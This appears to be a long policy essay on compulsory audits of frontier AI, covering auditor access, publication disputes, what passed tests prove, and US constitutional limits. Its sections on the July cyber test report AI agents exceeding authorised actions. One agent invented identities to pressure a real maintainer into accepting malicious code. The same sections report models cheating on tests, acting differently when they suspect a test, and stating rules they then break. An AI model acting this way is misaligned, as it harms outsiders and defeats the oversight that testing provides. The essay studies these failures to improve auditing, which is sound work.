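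Auditors who work inside a company understand it better, but they may also grow fond of it. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, the legal scholar Lilian Edwards calls this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, worries that staff become "almost your friends". Enron's auditor, Andersen, had offices at Enron, which is a good reason to take this risk seriously. Changing the audit team regularly would help if there were enough people to form a second team.

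Chiodo also thinks an audit team needs an expert to match every role on the development team. Most such experts work for developers, and many own shares in them. Accounting firms could supply people who can check records and internal controls, but, as Desai says, that doesn't qualify them to judge how a model behaves. Brundage and colleagues suggest training university researchers, including graduate students, who have many of the technical skills and could use the extra income.

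Better pay would help to attract them. In Gujarat, the researchers offered nearly twice the usual fee, and more auditors volunteered than they needed.

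## How much a developer must open to its examiners

Even an auditor who had no stake in Heron's developer and didn't fear losing the contract could miss the problem if the company shared only the test score of 48. The auditor would have to read the test to learn that it left out the hardest laboratory steps, and run the model, preferably with its safeguards off, to learn how good Heron is at them. Each further kind of access lets the auditor answer another question but also gives the developer another concern.

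### From black-box to white-box access

An examiner with black-box access sees only what a customer sees. At each step, a language model calculates a probability for every possible next word or part of a word, and the software then picks one. An examiner who can also see those probabilities has what specialists often call grey-box access, and may notice that Heron came close to giving a dangerous answer.

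White-box access lets the examiner inspect a model's weights and activations. The weights are the billions of numbers set by training, and the activations are the numbers the model computes from them, layer by layer, while handling a particular input. With the weights, an examiner can calculate how small changes to a question would affect the chance of a forbidden answer, which is much faster than guessing at rewordings. The examiner can also retrain a copy of the model on some biology questions to see what someone who stole the weights might get out of it.

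In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors need more than customer-style access. They argued that white-box access lets auditors mount stronger attacks, retrain the model and study more closely how it works. They also wanted auditors to have "outside-the-box" access to materials such as code, training data, documents and the developer's own test results. They asked auditors to disclose what access they had, which takes almost no effort and would make many audit reports easier to interpret.

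*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) cites an experiment that supports Casper's side. Teams of auditors looked for a hidden objective in a language model. A team with the weights and training data found it, while the team that could only query the model did not. Other research cited in the paper found a smaller advantage, with tools that read a model's internals only slightly better at detecting deception than tools that read its outputs.

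| What the examiner gets | A question it could answer about Heron | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs and outputs | Will Heron explain the missing laboratory steps to someone who asks cleverly? | little more than customers see, unless the safeguards are off |
| Word probabilities | How close did it come to a dangerous answer? | useful data for anyone trying to copy the model |
| Activations | Does Heron internally distinguish a test from real use? | details of the model's design |
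| Weights | Could a thief train the safeguards away? | the whole product, if a copy gets out |
| Training data | Had Heron already seen the test questions? | the developer's recipe, and personal information |
| Logs | What have customers and the company's own agents done with it? | private conversations |
| Internal documents | What did managers know when they approved the release? | business plans and evidence for lawsuits |
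| Staff interviews | Did anyone object, and what did nobody write down? | employees, to retaliation |
| Computing power | Does a rare failure appear after many attempts? | very little, but it costs money |
| Time | Do the first answers survive a second look? | the release date |

Black-box access also carries some risk for the developer. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary queries to work out features of a model's design, extract training data and train imitations. But developers already accept that risk from millions of paying customers, so it is a weak reason to refuse an examiner.

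### Documents, interviews and time

Internal documents can change an examiner's conclusion even if nobody runs another test. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had greatly sped up its research, but described the gain as less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company put its central estimate just below two and thought it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read both versions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. The second conclusion would have been much harder to reach from the public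 version alone.

Documents also let an examiner check the reasoning behind a reassuring claim. METR (2026) reviewed the February edition of the same report and found in May that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The evidence included a survey about the use of AI models, but METR thought the results showed little about the overall risk because of the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions.

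METR then had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working inside Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training computation, headcount and the use of AI. They spent roughly 27 person-weeks on one question, whereas the three Hugging Face investigators spent less than four on site between them. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing data.

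Computing power matters most when a failure is rare. If a trick for getting past Heron's safeguards works once in 10,000 attempts, an examiner who can make 1,000 attempts has about a 10% chance of seeing it work. With 30,000 attempts, the chance is about 95%. An access clause that doesn't specify how many queries the examiner may make, or who pays for them, could therefore leave a competent team with very little to report.

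### Can more questions make up for less access?

Goyal and colleagues tested whether an auditor could trade one resource for another. Their simulated auditor is a *probe*, a small neural network trained to do one auditing job. They varied how far into the model the probe could see (access), how many queries it got (data) and how large it was (their measure of computing power). They trained the probe 64 times on each combination, with different random choices each time, and measured how well it did. Then they drew curves connecting the combinations that did equally well. If 1,000 queries without access to the model's internals work as well as 100 with it, for example, the auditor can make up for the missing access with ten times as many queries.

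The first task was to estimate a model's fairness gap, the difference in how it treats two groups. If a model approves 60% of one group's loan applications and 45% of the other's, the gap is 0.15. The researchers trained 1,650 small models with gaps of many sizes on artificial data, and gave the probe 4 to 100 queries per estimate.

A dishonest developer can manipulate an answer by reporting the model's response to a different input. For example, if the auditor asks about an applicant the model would reject, the developer might report the result for a very similar applicant the model would approve. The probe had to distinguish such swaps from honest answers across 1,500 small models.

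The third job, detecting lies, used four real language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (weights), namely Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen. Users asked each model whether statements were true, and in some conversations the model had hidden instructions to deceive them. An answer counted as a lie if a model with those instructions got a statement wrong that it got right without them. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instructions.

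Each score for manipulation and lies is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen dishonest answer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1.

| Job | More access | More data | A larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gaps | cuts the error by 0.01 to 0.03 | cuts it by 0.04 to 0.10 if the probe is large enough | cuts it by 0.02 to 0.10 |
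| Manipulated answers | raises the average score from 0.50 to about 0.69 | helps up to about 100 queries per model | rarely helps |
| Lies | the first visible layer adds 0.13 on average, each later one 0.01 or less | going from 100 to 3,000 conversations adds 0.17 without internals, 0.06 with them | adds at most 0.035 with 3,000 conversations |

An auditor measuring fairness can largely replace deeper access to the model with more queries and a larger probe, because the fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, which the auditor can already see.

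If the probe saw only the final yes or no, no number of queries helped it detect manipulation, because an "approve" looks the same for every applicant. Access to the layer nearest the input improved detection, probably because that layer kept traces of the real applicant that later layers had lost. The researchers add that it would be harder for a developer to fake many layers of activations convincingly than to change one answer.

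For detecting lies, more conversations mostly could not make up for a lack of access to the hidden layers, though the gap was small. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 conversations and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 conversations and one layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 conversations and one layer. Mistral was an exception, where more conversations could make up for the missing layers. Scores from the text alone also varied by model, from 0.78 for Mistral to 0.91 for Gemma, so a rule about access based on one model might be wrong for another.

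The probe did much worse on kinds of lies it had not trained on. With full access and the most data, its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one new setting, where a model under pressure over possible harm chose a different answer from the one it would normally give, the probe did no better than guessing, scoring 0.49 on Llama and 0.47 on Mistral. More training data usually made these results slightly worse, perhaps because the probe had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. This makes a probe less promising for catching Heron deliberately failing a biology test, because nobody has examples of Heron's real lies to train it on.

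The small models in the first two jobs had five inputs and three hidden layers, so they were very unlike a frontier model. The language models were real, but most of their lies were ones they had been told to produce. The researchers also knew the right answer in every case, which an auditor would not. Their curves use the best of 64 runs on the test data, which overstates the probe's performance, though a better method might beat it. None of the jobs involved retraining a model or searching for a dangerous ability, which are two of the main reasons for wanting the weights.

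So a legislator shouldn't copy these exchange rates into a statute. Goyal and colleagues are right to advise, more generally, that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose of an audit. A developer could reasonably cite the fairness result to justify offering a bias auditor more queries but no access to the model's internals, but not to refuse that access to an auditor who suspects it of swapping the answers.

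### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose labelling each audit with one of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much the auditors had to take on trust. The claims about Heron below are illustrative examples.

| Level | What the auditors do | What they might be able to say about Heron |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | examine a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | the version we received did not get a novice through our tests |
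| AAL-2 | see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and assess risks across the company | records and interviews support the company's account of its precautions, including for internal use |
| AAL-3 | take fewer assumptions for granted and cover the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | we checked for ourselves almost everything our conclusion depends on |
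| AAL-4 | rule out significant deception by the company | the company is not hiding a failed test or a more dangerous version |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of practice in January 2026. They think frontier developers in general should start there, while the most advanced companies should aim to reach AAL-2 soon. Nobody can yet carry out an audit at the top two levels, and they want governments, philanthropists and developers to pay for research and trials.

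AAL-4 is hard to reach. To know that the company has no secret version of Heron, auditors would have to account for how it had used all its chips. This is one reason Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see records of how a company allocates its computing power. Auditors would also need a way to confirm that the model they tested is the one customers use. Nobody could meet a legal requirement for AAL-4 today, but labelling each audit with its level would stop a company from presenting a week of AAL-1 testing as proof that it has nothing to hide.

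METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and went deeper than AAL-1 seems to require. But it concentrated on how much AI was speeding up the company's research, so its work doesn't amount to an AAL-2 assessment of the whole company.

### What developers fear, and what might reassure them

Developers' main reasons for refusing access are that a competitor could learn how they train their models, a thief could steal the weights, and an outsider could read what users believed was private. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says it does not publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it could help malicious people and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. Its answer was to give evaluators deep access and let them publish their evidence and reasoned conclusions.

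The fear of theft is reasonable, because every examiner who holds a secret is another target. METR (2026) disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to public AI models in March and used a substantial amount of its credit. In May, others probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection that METR had left exposed by mistake. METR believes that neither group got anything sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near misses. If five outside organisations each held a copy of Heron's weights, and each had a 2% chance per year of having it stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be almost 10% per year.

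That is a good argument against handing out copies, but examiners seldom need to take one away. They can work in a secure room at the developer's offices, or run their test programs on the developer's computers and receive only the results. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few members of the audit team read the most sensitive material on site under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having AI summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share. The second idea works only if the auditors can trust the AI, and they would have little reason to trust Heron's summary of its own faults.

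An examiner could protect users' privacy by using the company's systems to count the conversations in which Heron gave detailed help with a pathogen, then reading a small sample with the names removed. Someone would have to check that the search caught the right conversations. The Hugging Face investigators found far more transcripts when OpenAI used a simpler search.

Examiners also need to keep their test questions secret, because a developer that sees them in advance can train its model to answer them well. Brundage and colleagues therefore want protection against such gaming. Secrecy is harder to maintain when tests run on the developer's computers, since the company may be able to record every question. An examiner could hold back some questions until the last day, or run them on hardware that neither side controls alone.

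Anthropic's arrangement with METR, announced on 15 October, shows that a developer can give examiners much more access than the usual contract allows. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six have company equipment and workspace. A Ukrainian news report, Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), adds that their access roughly matches that of the company's own risk assessment teams, and that Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. But Anthropic chose these examiners, and it may be less forthcoming with one chosen by a regulator.

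### The dispute over publication

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI promised "editorial independence" a few days later. *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 13 October 2026) cites two people familiar with the talks who said both companies had privately sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

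The companies feared that evaluators working in their offices would take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company staff watch the evaluators work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. The bar on simultaneous work is a normal precaution, though a burden in a field with so few qualified people. Having staff watch would be worse for the examination, because an employee with doubts about Heron is unlikely to share them in front of a minder.

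Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control on 5 October, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October, according to Stan's *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (2026), which recounts the Reuters story. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before decide their own methods, findings and publications, but that firms new to its models need its approval to publish until they know the models better. OpenAI denied seeking approval over entire reports. It said that it usually removes confidential details, and that evaluators may disclose when it has made large cuts.

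Anthropic's exception for new firms is the more troubling of these positions. A new evaluator may well misread the data, but Anthropic could correct factual errors without the power to approve the report. The exception also gives Anthropic the most control over the evaluators who have the least reputation to lose and would benefit most from being invited back.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic said it could not veto METR's publications. It could require redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance, including customer data, legally privileged material and information about the design of its models. METR could say publicly whether it thought a redaction was justified, provided it didn't reveal the redacted material.

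METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) appeared on 5 November, after an eleven-week assessment. It concludes that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR lists the important evidence that it could and could not discuss.

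METR describes Anthropic's right in this case as covering *any* non-public information, which is much broader than the categories announced in October. The work began in August, so the older terms may have applied. Either way, the assessment shows that a promise not to veto a report guarantees little about its contents.

Readers could still dispute part of the evidence, a set of benchmark scores. METR estimated that these were rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, or 1.4 times as fast when it included models from all developers. Readers have to trust METR on the redacted evidence because they can't repeat an analysis of data they can't see. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports.

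One of Reuters' sources explained that such arguments keep recurring because what a company considers crucial intellectual property can also be what an examiner needs to judge the risk. For example, evidence that a new training method has made Heron much better at biology is valuable to a competitor and alarming to everyone else.

Brundage and colleagues would give the full report to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, while the public would get a summary or a redacted version. In Illinois, state officials will ordinarily get the redacted version too. A law could set different rules for different kinds of secrets, whatever the constitution allows a government to do with trade secrets. Instructions for making a pathogen will be as dangerous in ten years as they are now, and should stay secret. A training method may be common knowledge in two years, so a developer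 could withhold it for that long and then publish the redacted pages. In the meantime, a second team of examiners could read the unredacted evidence and state publicly whether it agrees with the first.

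## What a passed test establishes

Compulsory testing makes sense only if people learn something from the result. A failure is easy to interpret, because one dangerous answer shows that the model can give dangerous answers. Suppose instead that the company behind Heron gives its examiners everything they ask for, and they find nothing wrong. That result is harder to interpret, and the first difficulty is arithmetic.

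### No failures in 1,000 trials

If a model fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of no failures in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Statisticians usually rule out any value of *p* that would make that result less than 5% likely. Setting (1 − *p*)^*n* equal to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, which is about 3/*n* because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

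After 1,000 clean trials, Heron could therefore still fail 0.3% of the time. To lower that bound to one in a million, the examiners would need about three million clean trials.

ChatGPT was receiving about 2.5 billion messages a day by July 2025. Suppose Heron gets 100 million a day. If it leaked someone's personal information in 0.3% of its answers, that would be 300,000 leaks a day, and even a rate of one in a million would mean 100 a day. Dangerous requests are much rarer. If one message in 100,000 asks for help with a serious crime, Heron gets 1,000 such requests a day. A failure rate of 0.3% would then produce three dangerous answers a day, and a rate of one in a million would produce one every 2.7 years or so.

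### Attackers don't choose at random

The formula is valid only if later requests come from the same mix as the test questions. That is roughly true of customers who want help with their homework, but an attacker looks for requests that work. Suppose one wording in a million gets past Heron's safeguards. An attacker who learns from each refusal might find it after a few hundred attempts. The failure rate would then be close to 100% for anyone who used that wording, including people who read about it on a forum.

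When the danger is misuse, examiners should also report how hard they tried to defeat the safeguards. "Three experienced red-teamers failed to get past the safeguards in 200 hours" is more informative than "the model refused 99.99% of dangerous requests", though it is only weak evidence of what an attacker could do in 2,000 hours.

The trials may not be independent either. A thousand rewordings of one question are closer to one trial than to a thousand, so the formula will give a bound that is much too low.

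### Abilities the tester didn't draw out

A model may do badly on a test of ability because it can't do the task, or because the examiner gave it too little time, the wrong tools or poor instructions. Ten attempts without a success are consistent with a success rate of up to 26%. Examiners should treat a score like Heron's 48 as a minimum, since a better examiner might get a higher score from the same model.

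Removing a model's safeguards and giving it a skilled criminal's tools reveals more of its abilities. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute did this in a way that put strangers at risk.

### The institute's July test

The agents in the institute's 122 runs had to solve a challenge on a simulated network, but they could also reach the real internet, partly so they could download tools. Some used that access to act against real people and organisations.

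In the worst case that UK AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project, meaning software to which anyone can propose changes. It invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, but the maintainer refused. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being alert.

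Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone. The institute lists several faults of its own, including instructions that in some runs made the challenge look impossible within the rules. Those instructions don't explain all the misbehaviour, because some agents also misbehaved in runs with correct ones. The agents had no explicit instruction against using the internet this way, and the institute had no system monitoring for it during the runs. The security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour. It had earlier judged open internet access an acceptable risk, and it admits that it didn't reassess that risk quickly enough as models improved.

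Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts unauthorised actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also covers break-ins by Claude models during tests built by an outside partner. It attributes the incidents to weak operational security and to two faults in the models, which interpreted evidence in ways that let them continue and were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that in one of the partner's tests, a model broke into a real website with the same name as the test's fictional target.

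OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was the only other model to act outside the rules in the July test, doing so in one of its 35 runs. If that is its true rate, an examiner who repeated the 35 runs would have a 36% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The other five models took no unauthorised actions in 44 runs between them, or about nine each. Nine clean runs are consistent with a failure rate of up to 28%.

### Passing one test and failing the next

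*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how the institute later replayed the incident in a simulation. The researchers went back to the point just before the attack, edited the agent's summary of its work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, and let the agent continue. Even with 16 such edits, Mythos 5 attacked in every run. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the rules. Six of the seven models in this experiment showed a similar gap between their answers and their actions, so an examiner who only asked questions could have passed all six.

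When the researchers also added a section telling the agent not to attack, Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. At that rate, an examiner who stopped after ten runs would have a 28% chance of seeing no attack.

The researchers then tested eight models in 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also read each model's reasoning to see why the models stopped in the other runs.

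| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | against the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | against the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | against the rules or harmful |
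| GPT-5.5 | 0% | practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both have perfect scores, but GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack looked too difficult. It might well have attacked in easier scenarios. GPT-5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had also frequently attacked in the replay of the July incident, which began when the agent was already about to attack. An examiner who ran only the 100 scenarios would have thought both models very safe. Opus 4.8 may also look better than it should, because it often reached the limit on how much text it could handle before a run ended.

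### Models that recognise a test

The newer Anthropic models in the table attacked much less often than Mythos 5, but they were also much more likely to suspect they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of its runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have contributed to the improvement, while the institute can't rule out that the newer models behaved well because they recognised the test. Both explanations could be partly right. If recognition explains most of the improvement, the newer models' test results, like those of Volkswagen's diesels, are a poor guide to how they behave outside tests.

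How much a clean result establishes depends on how often the model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic found that its earlier Mythos Preview privately considered that it might be in a test in about 29% of transcripts, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects a test, so only the other trials are informative. If it suspects a test in 29% of 1,000 clean trials, 710 informative trials remain, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises only from 0.3% to about 0.4%. If it suspects a test in 99% of them, ten remain and the bound is 26%.

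The average may be misleading, because Mythos Preview's suspicion rose in the scenarios that mattered most, such as those about resisting shutdown. Examiners can also count a suspicion only if it appears in the model's written reasoning. Krywko reports that in August the non-profit lab Transluce kept its tasks the same but varied who seemed to be asking. Models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to work for an AI company, though the effect was small on average. Newer models no longer mentioned the user's identity in their reasoning, as older ones sometimes had.

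Recognizing a test can also make a model look worse than it is. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of the simulated runs, and a model might attack more freely if it treats everyone it meets as fictional. Järviniemi and colleagues would still count such attacks as important evidence, because in July Mythos 5 treated a real maintainer as part of a simulation.

UK AISI has observed that testing whether a model *will* misbehave is a much harder scientific problem than testing whether it can. In the institute's tests, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 spontaneously tried to sabotage safety research. UK AISI called this encouraging but warned that the models might have recognised that they were being tested and that it had tried only a limited number of scenarios.

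Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who audits AI companies, wants examiners to sample a model's behaviour when it has no indication that it is being observed. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, objects that random samples of ordinary use don't reveal new problems before they happen. Both are right, which is a good reason to test models before release and monitor them afterwards.

### Duties for the examiner

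After the July incident, examiners must choose between testing on the open internet, which is realistic but can harm strangers, and testing in a sealed simulation, which protects strangers but may be easier for a model to recognise. UK AISI simulated every action when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release, and its *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that test environments must prevent harm however the model behaves. Putting safety first is surely right, because the maintainer in July had never agreed to take part in an experiment, but it means accepting somewhat weaker evidence.

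Anthropic first responded to the incident by calling for a broader conversation about how to test capable agents safely, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). By the end of August, it had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow a set of rules. Under these rules, testers should normally run cyber tests without internet access and verify before each test that there is none. They should confirm that the model can complete the task legitimately, tell it explicitly what is off limits, and monitor runs live to end any that go out of bounds.

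The institute is adopting similar precautions. It has also searched about 40,000 transcripts of earlier tests for misconduct it might have missed, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

A law that compels testing will lead to more tests, so it should impose duties like these on examiners. It should also require them to tell anyone their tests affect, as the institute did in July. The July FRONTIER Act is weak on this point because its limit on lawsuits against licensed examiners might leave someone without a claim if a merely careless test damaged their software.

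### A yearly audit and a new model every two months

If an examiner had tested Mythos 5 in July 2026, the results would soon have applied to an old model. Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1 by 9 September, and it announced Mythos 5.2 in November. Over the same months, OpenAI went from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra and then GPT-6.2 Astra. If a company releases a model every two months and an examiner tests only the current one once a year, five of every six models will go untested.

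A model can also change without getting a new name. About a month after Mythos Preview's launch, a newer version succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts at a simulated attack that no model had completed before, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to the British institute before release, the first time it had bypassed the institute (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*). Ruberry (2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*) wrote that the company had declined to submit it. Part of the reason may be that Anthropic had paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models after the July incidents. The institute's simulations later suggested that Mythos 5.1 behaved much better than Mythos 5, but the institute published that result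 more than six weeks after the release.

A yearly visit is often enough for things that change slowly, such as whether the safety team has the authority to stop a release. A compliance auditor can also look back through the records of all six models. But testers should run a new round of tests whenever a company releases a more capable model or substantially changes an old one.

### False reassurance

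Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches half of those. About 5% of the models that pass are then dangerous, so the test has roughly halved the risk. A pass could still do harm if it makes people careless.

Suppose that, without a test, companies would release every model cautiously, to a few vetted users at first, and that this would prevent nine-tenths of the harm. The ten dangerous models would then do as much harm as one released without precautions. If companies drop those precautions for any model that passes, the five dangerous models that pass will do five times as much harm as all ten would have done without the test. If companies keep the precautions, the test halves the harm.

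Anthropic's own search for incidents shows how easily a clean result can mislead. In July, the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests and found three break-ins. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), that search missed a set of transcripts from tests with internet access, which contained a fourth break-in. The company discovered the gap in August while collecting records to share with METR, before the outside review began. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

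Outside testers have also found many faults directly. In July 2026, the British institute tested five leading models for cheating on cyber tasks, and all five cheated (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). Developers have fixed some of the problems that outsiders found. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that the American institute had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent that together could have let an attacker take control of a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day. That same month, Anthropic described how government testers had found a general way past its safeguards, which led it to redesign them rather than only block that method. After the July 2026 incidents, Anthropic built a system that stops a model when it tries to break out of a test.

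None of those tests had to be perfect to be useful, and the case for compulsory testing is stronger if it rests on the faults testers find than on the models they pass. But someone also has to act on those faults. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, the British institute learned that the model carried out simulated attacks more often than two of OpenAI's earlier models (UK AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). The voluntary arrangement left the response to OpenAI.

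Lawmakers can reduce false reassurance by controlling how examiners report a pass. People tend to relax when they see a certificate marked "safe". Heron's examiners would do better to report that five red-teamers made 3,000 attempts on the version of 3 November without causing a failure, that the true failure rate for requests like theirs could still be 0.1%, and that the result lapses when the company changes the model.

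## Limits on the power to compel

A company that doesn't want outsiders examining its model can challenge a testing law in court. In the United States, the main example here, it would rely on constitutional protections against unreasonable searches, the taking of property without compensation, and compelled speech. None of these seems likely to defeat a carefully written testing law, but each affects how lawmakers should write one.

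### Searches

The Fourth Amendment protects businesses as well as homes from unreasonable searches. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), an Idaho plumbing and electrical firm turned away a federal safety inspector who had no warrant, and the Supreme Court sided with the firm. The inspector could have gotten a warrant without suspecting a violation, by showing that the firm had been chosen under a neutral inspection plan.

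A few industries have less protection from warrantless inspections. In *New York v. Burger* (1987), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a warrantless inspection in which police found stolen vehicles at a Brooklyn junkyard, because junkyards were "closely regulated". Even in such an industry, warrantless inspections must be necessary to serve a substantial government interest, and the law must limit their time, place and scope.

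Frontier AI probably doesn't yet count as a closely regulated industry. In *City of Los Angeles, California v. Patel* (2015), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule under which hotel owners could be jailed for up to six months for refusing to show police their guest registers. The court had recognised only four closely regulated industries in 45 years (liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards). It declined to add hotels because they did not pose a "clear and significant risk to the public welfare" (quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *High court strikes down L.A. law on motel, hotel registry inspections*, 2015). A regulator could argue that Heron does pose such a risk, and Open Casebook lists lower-court rulings that treat drug manufacturing as closely regulated. But AI developers have no comparable history of government oversight.

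A testing law can work without this exception. *Patel* requires only that a business be able to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before it faces a penalty for refusing. Little, in *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, reads this as the rule for most government inspection programmes. Officials can send an administrative subpoena, usually a simple form that requires no suspicion of wrongdoing, and the company can ask a judge to cancel it. If officials need to inspect by surprise, they can get a warrant without telling the company.

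The Fourth Amendment still applies to a private auditor's search if the government is responsible for it. In 1989 the Supreme Court treated drug tests that private railroads carried out under federal safety rules as government searches, although it upheld them. The Illinois audit should still survive a challenge, because the attorney general has to sue to collect a fine, which lets the company put its objections to a judge before paying. The FRONTIER Act's daily fines are more vulnerable. A company that spent 60 days contesting a demand and lost could owe $60 million, which a court might see as a penalty for objecting. Lawmakers could avoid this by pausing the fine until a judge has ruled.

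### Trade secrets

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must pay for private property it takes for public use. The closest precedent for AI testing is *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), in which the U.S. Supreme Court considered a law that required pesticide makers to submit safety data before selling a product. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its data. The EPA could use the data to assess competitors' later applications and publish some of it.

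The court first decided that trade secrets are property. Their value depends on excluding other people, so disclosure can destroy it. The court then asked whether Monsanto had a reasonable expectation of secrecy when it handed over the data. The answer depended on when it did so, because Congress had changed the rules twice.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the pesticide law said | Is later use or disclosure a taking? |
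|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | nothing about keeping safety data secret | no |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | the EPA would protect data marked as trade secrets | yes, if it breaks that promise and compensation falls short |
| After 30 September 1978 | the EPA could use the data under set terms and publish safety data | no |

For the last period, the court saw a voluntary exchange. Monsanto knew the conditions, they were rationally related to a legitimate government interest, and the company accepted them in return for the right to sell. If it valued secrecy more, it could choose to sell the pesticide only abroad. For the middle period, the government had made an explicit promise and might break it. Even then, Monsanto could not stop the EPA. The use was public, although competitors benefited most directly, so the company's remedy was money.

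Most AI audits would take much less from a company than the EPA took from Monsanto. For example, an auditor who reads Heron's biological weapons test under a confidentiality agreement doesn't publish it. Brundage and colleagues base their proposal on secure access partly because many safety details are legitimately confidential. *Monsanto* also suggests that a law could make redactions expire if it gives companies advance notice. Applying that rule to reports already submitted under a promise of secrecy would be much riskier.

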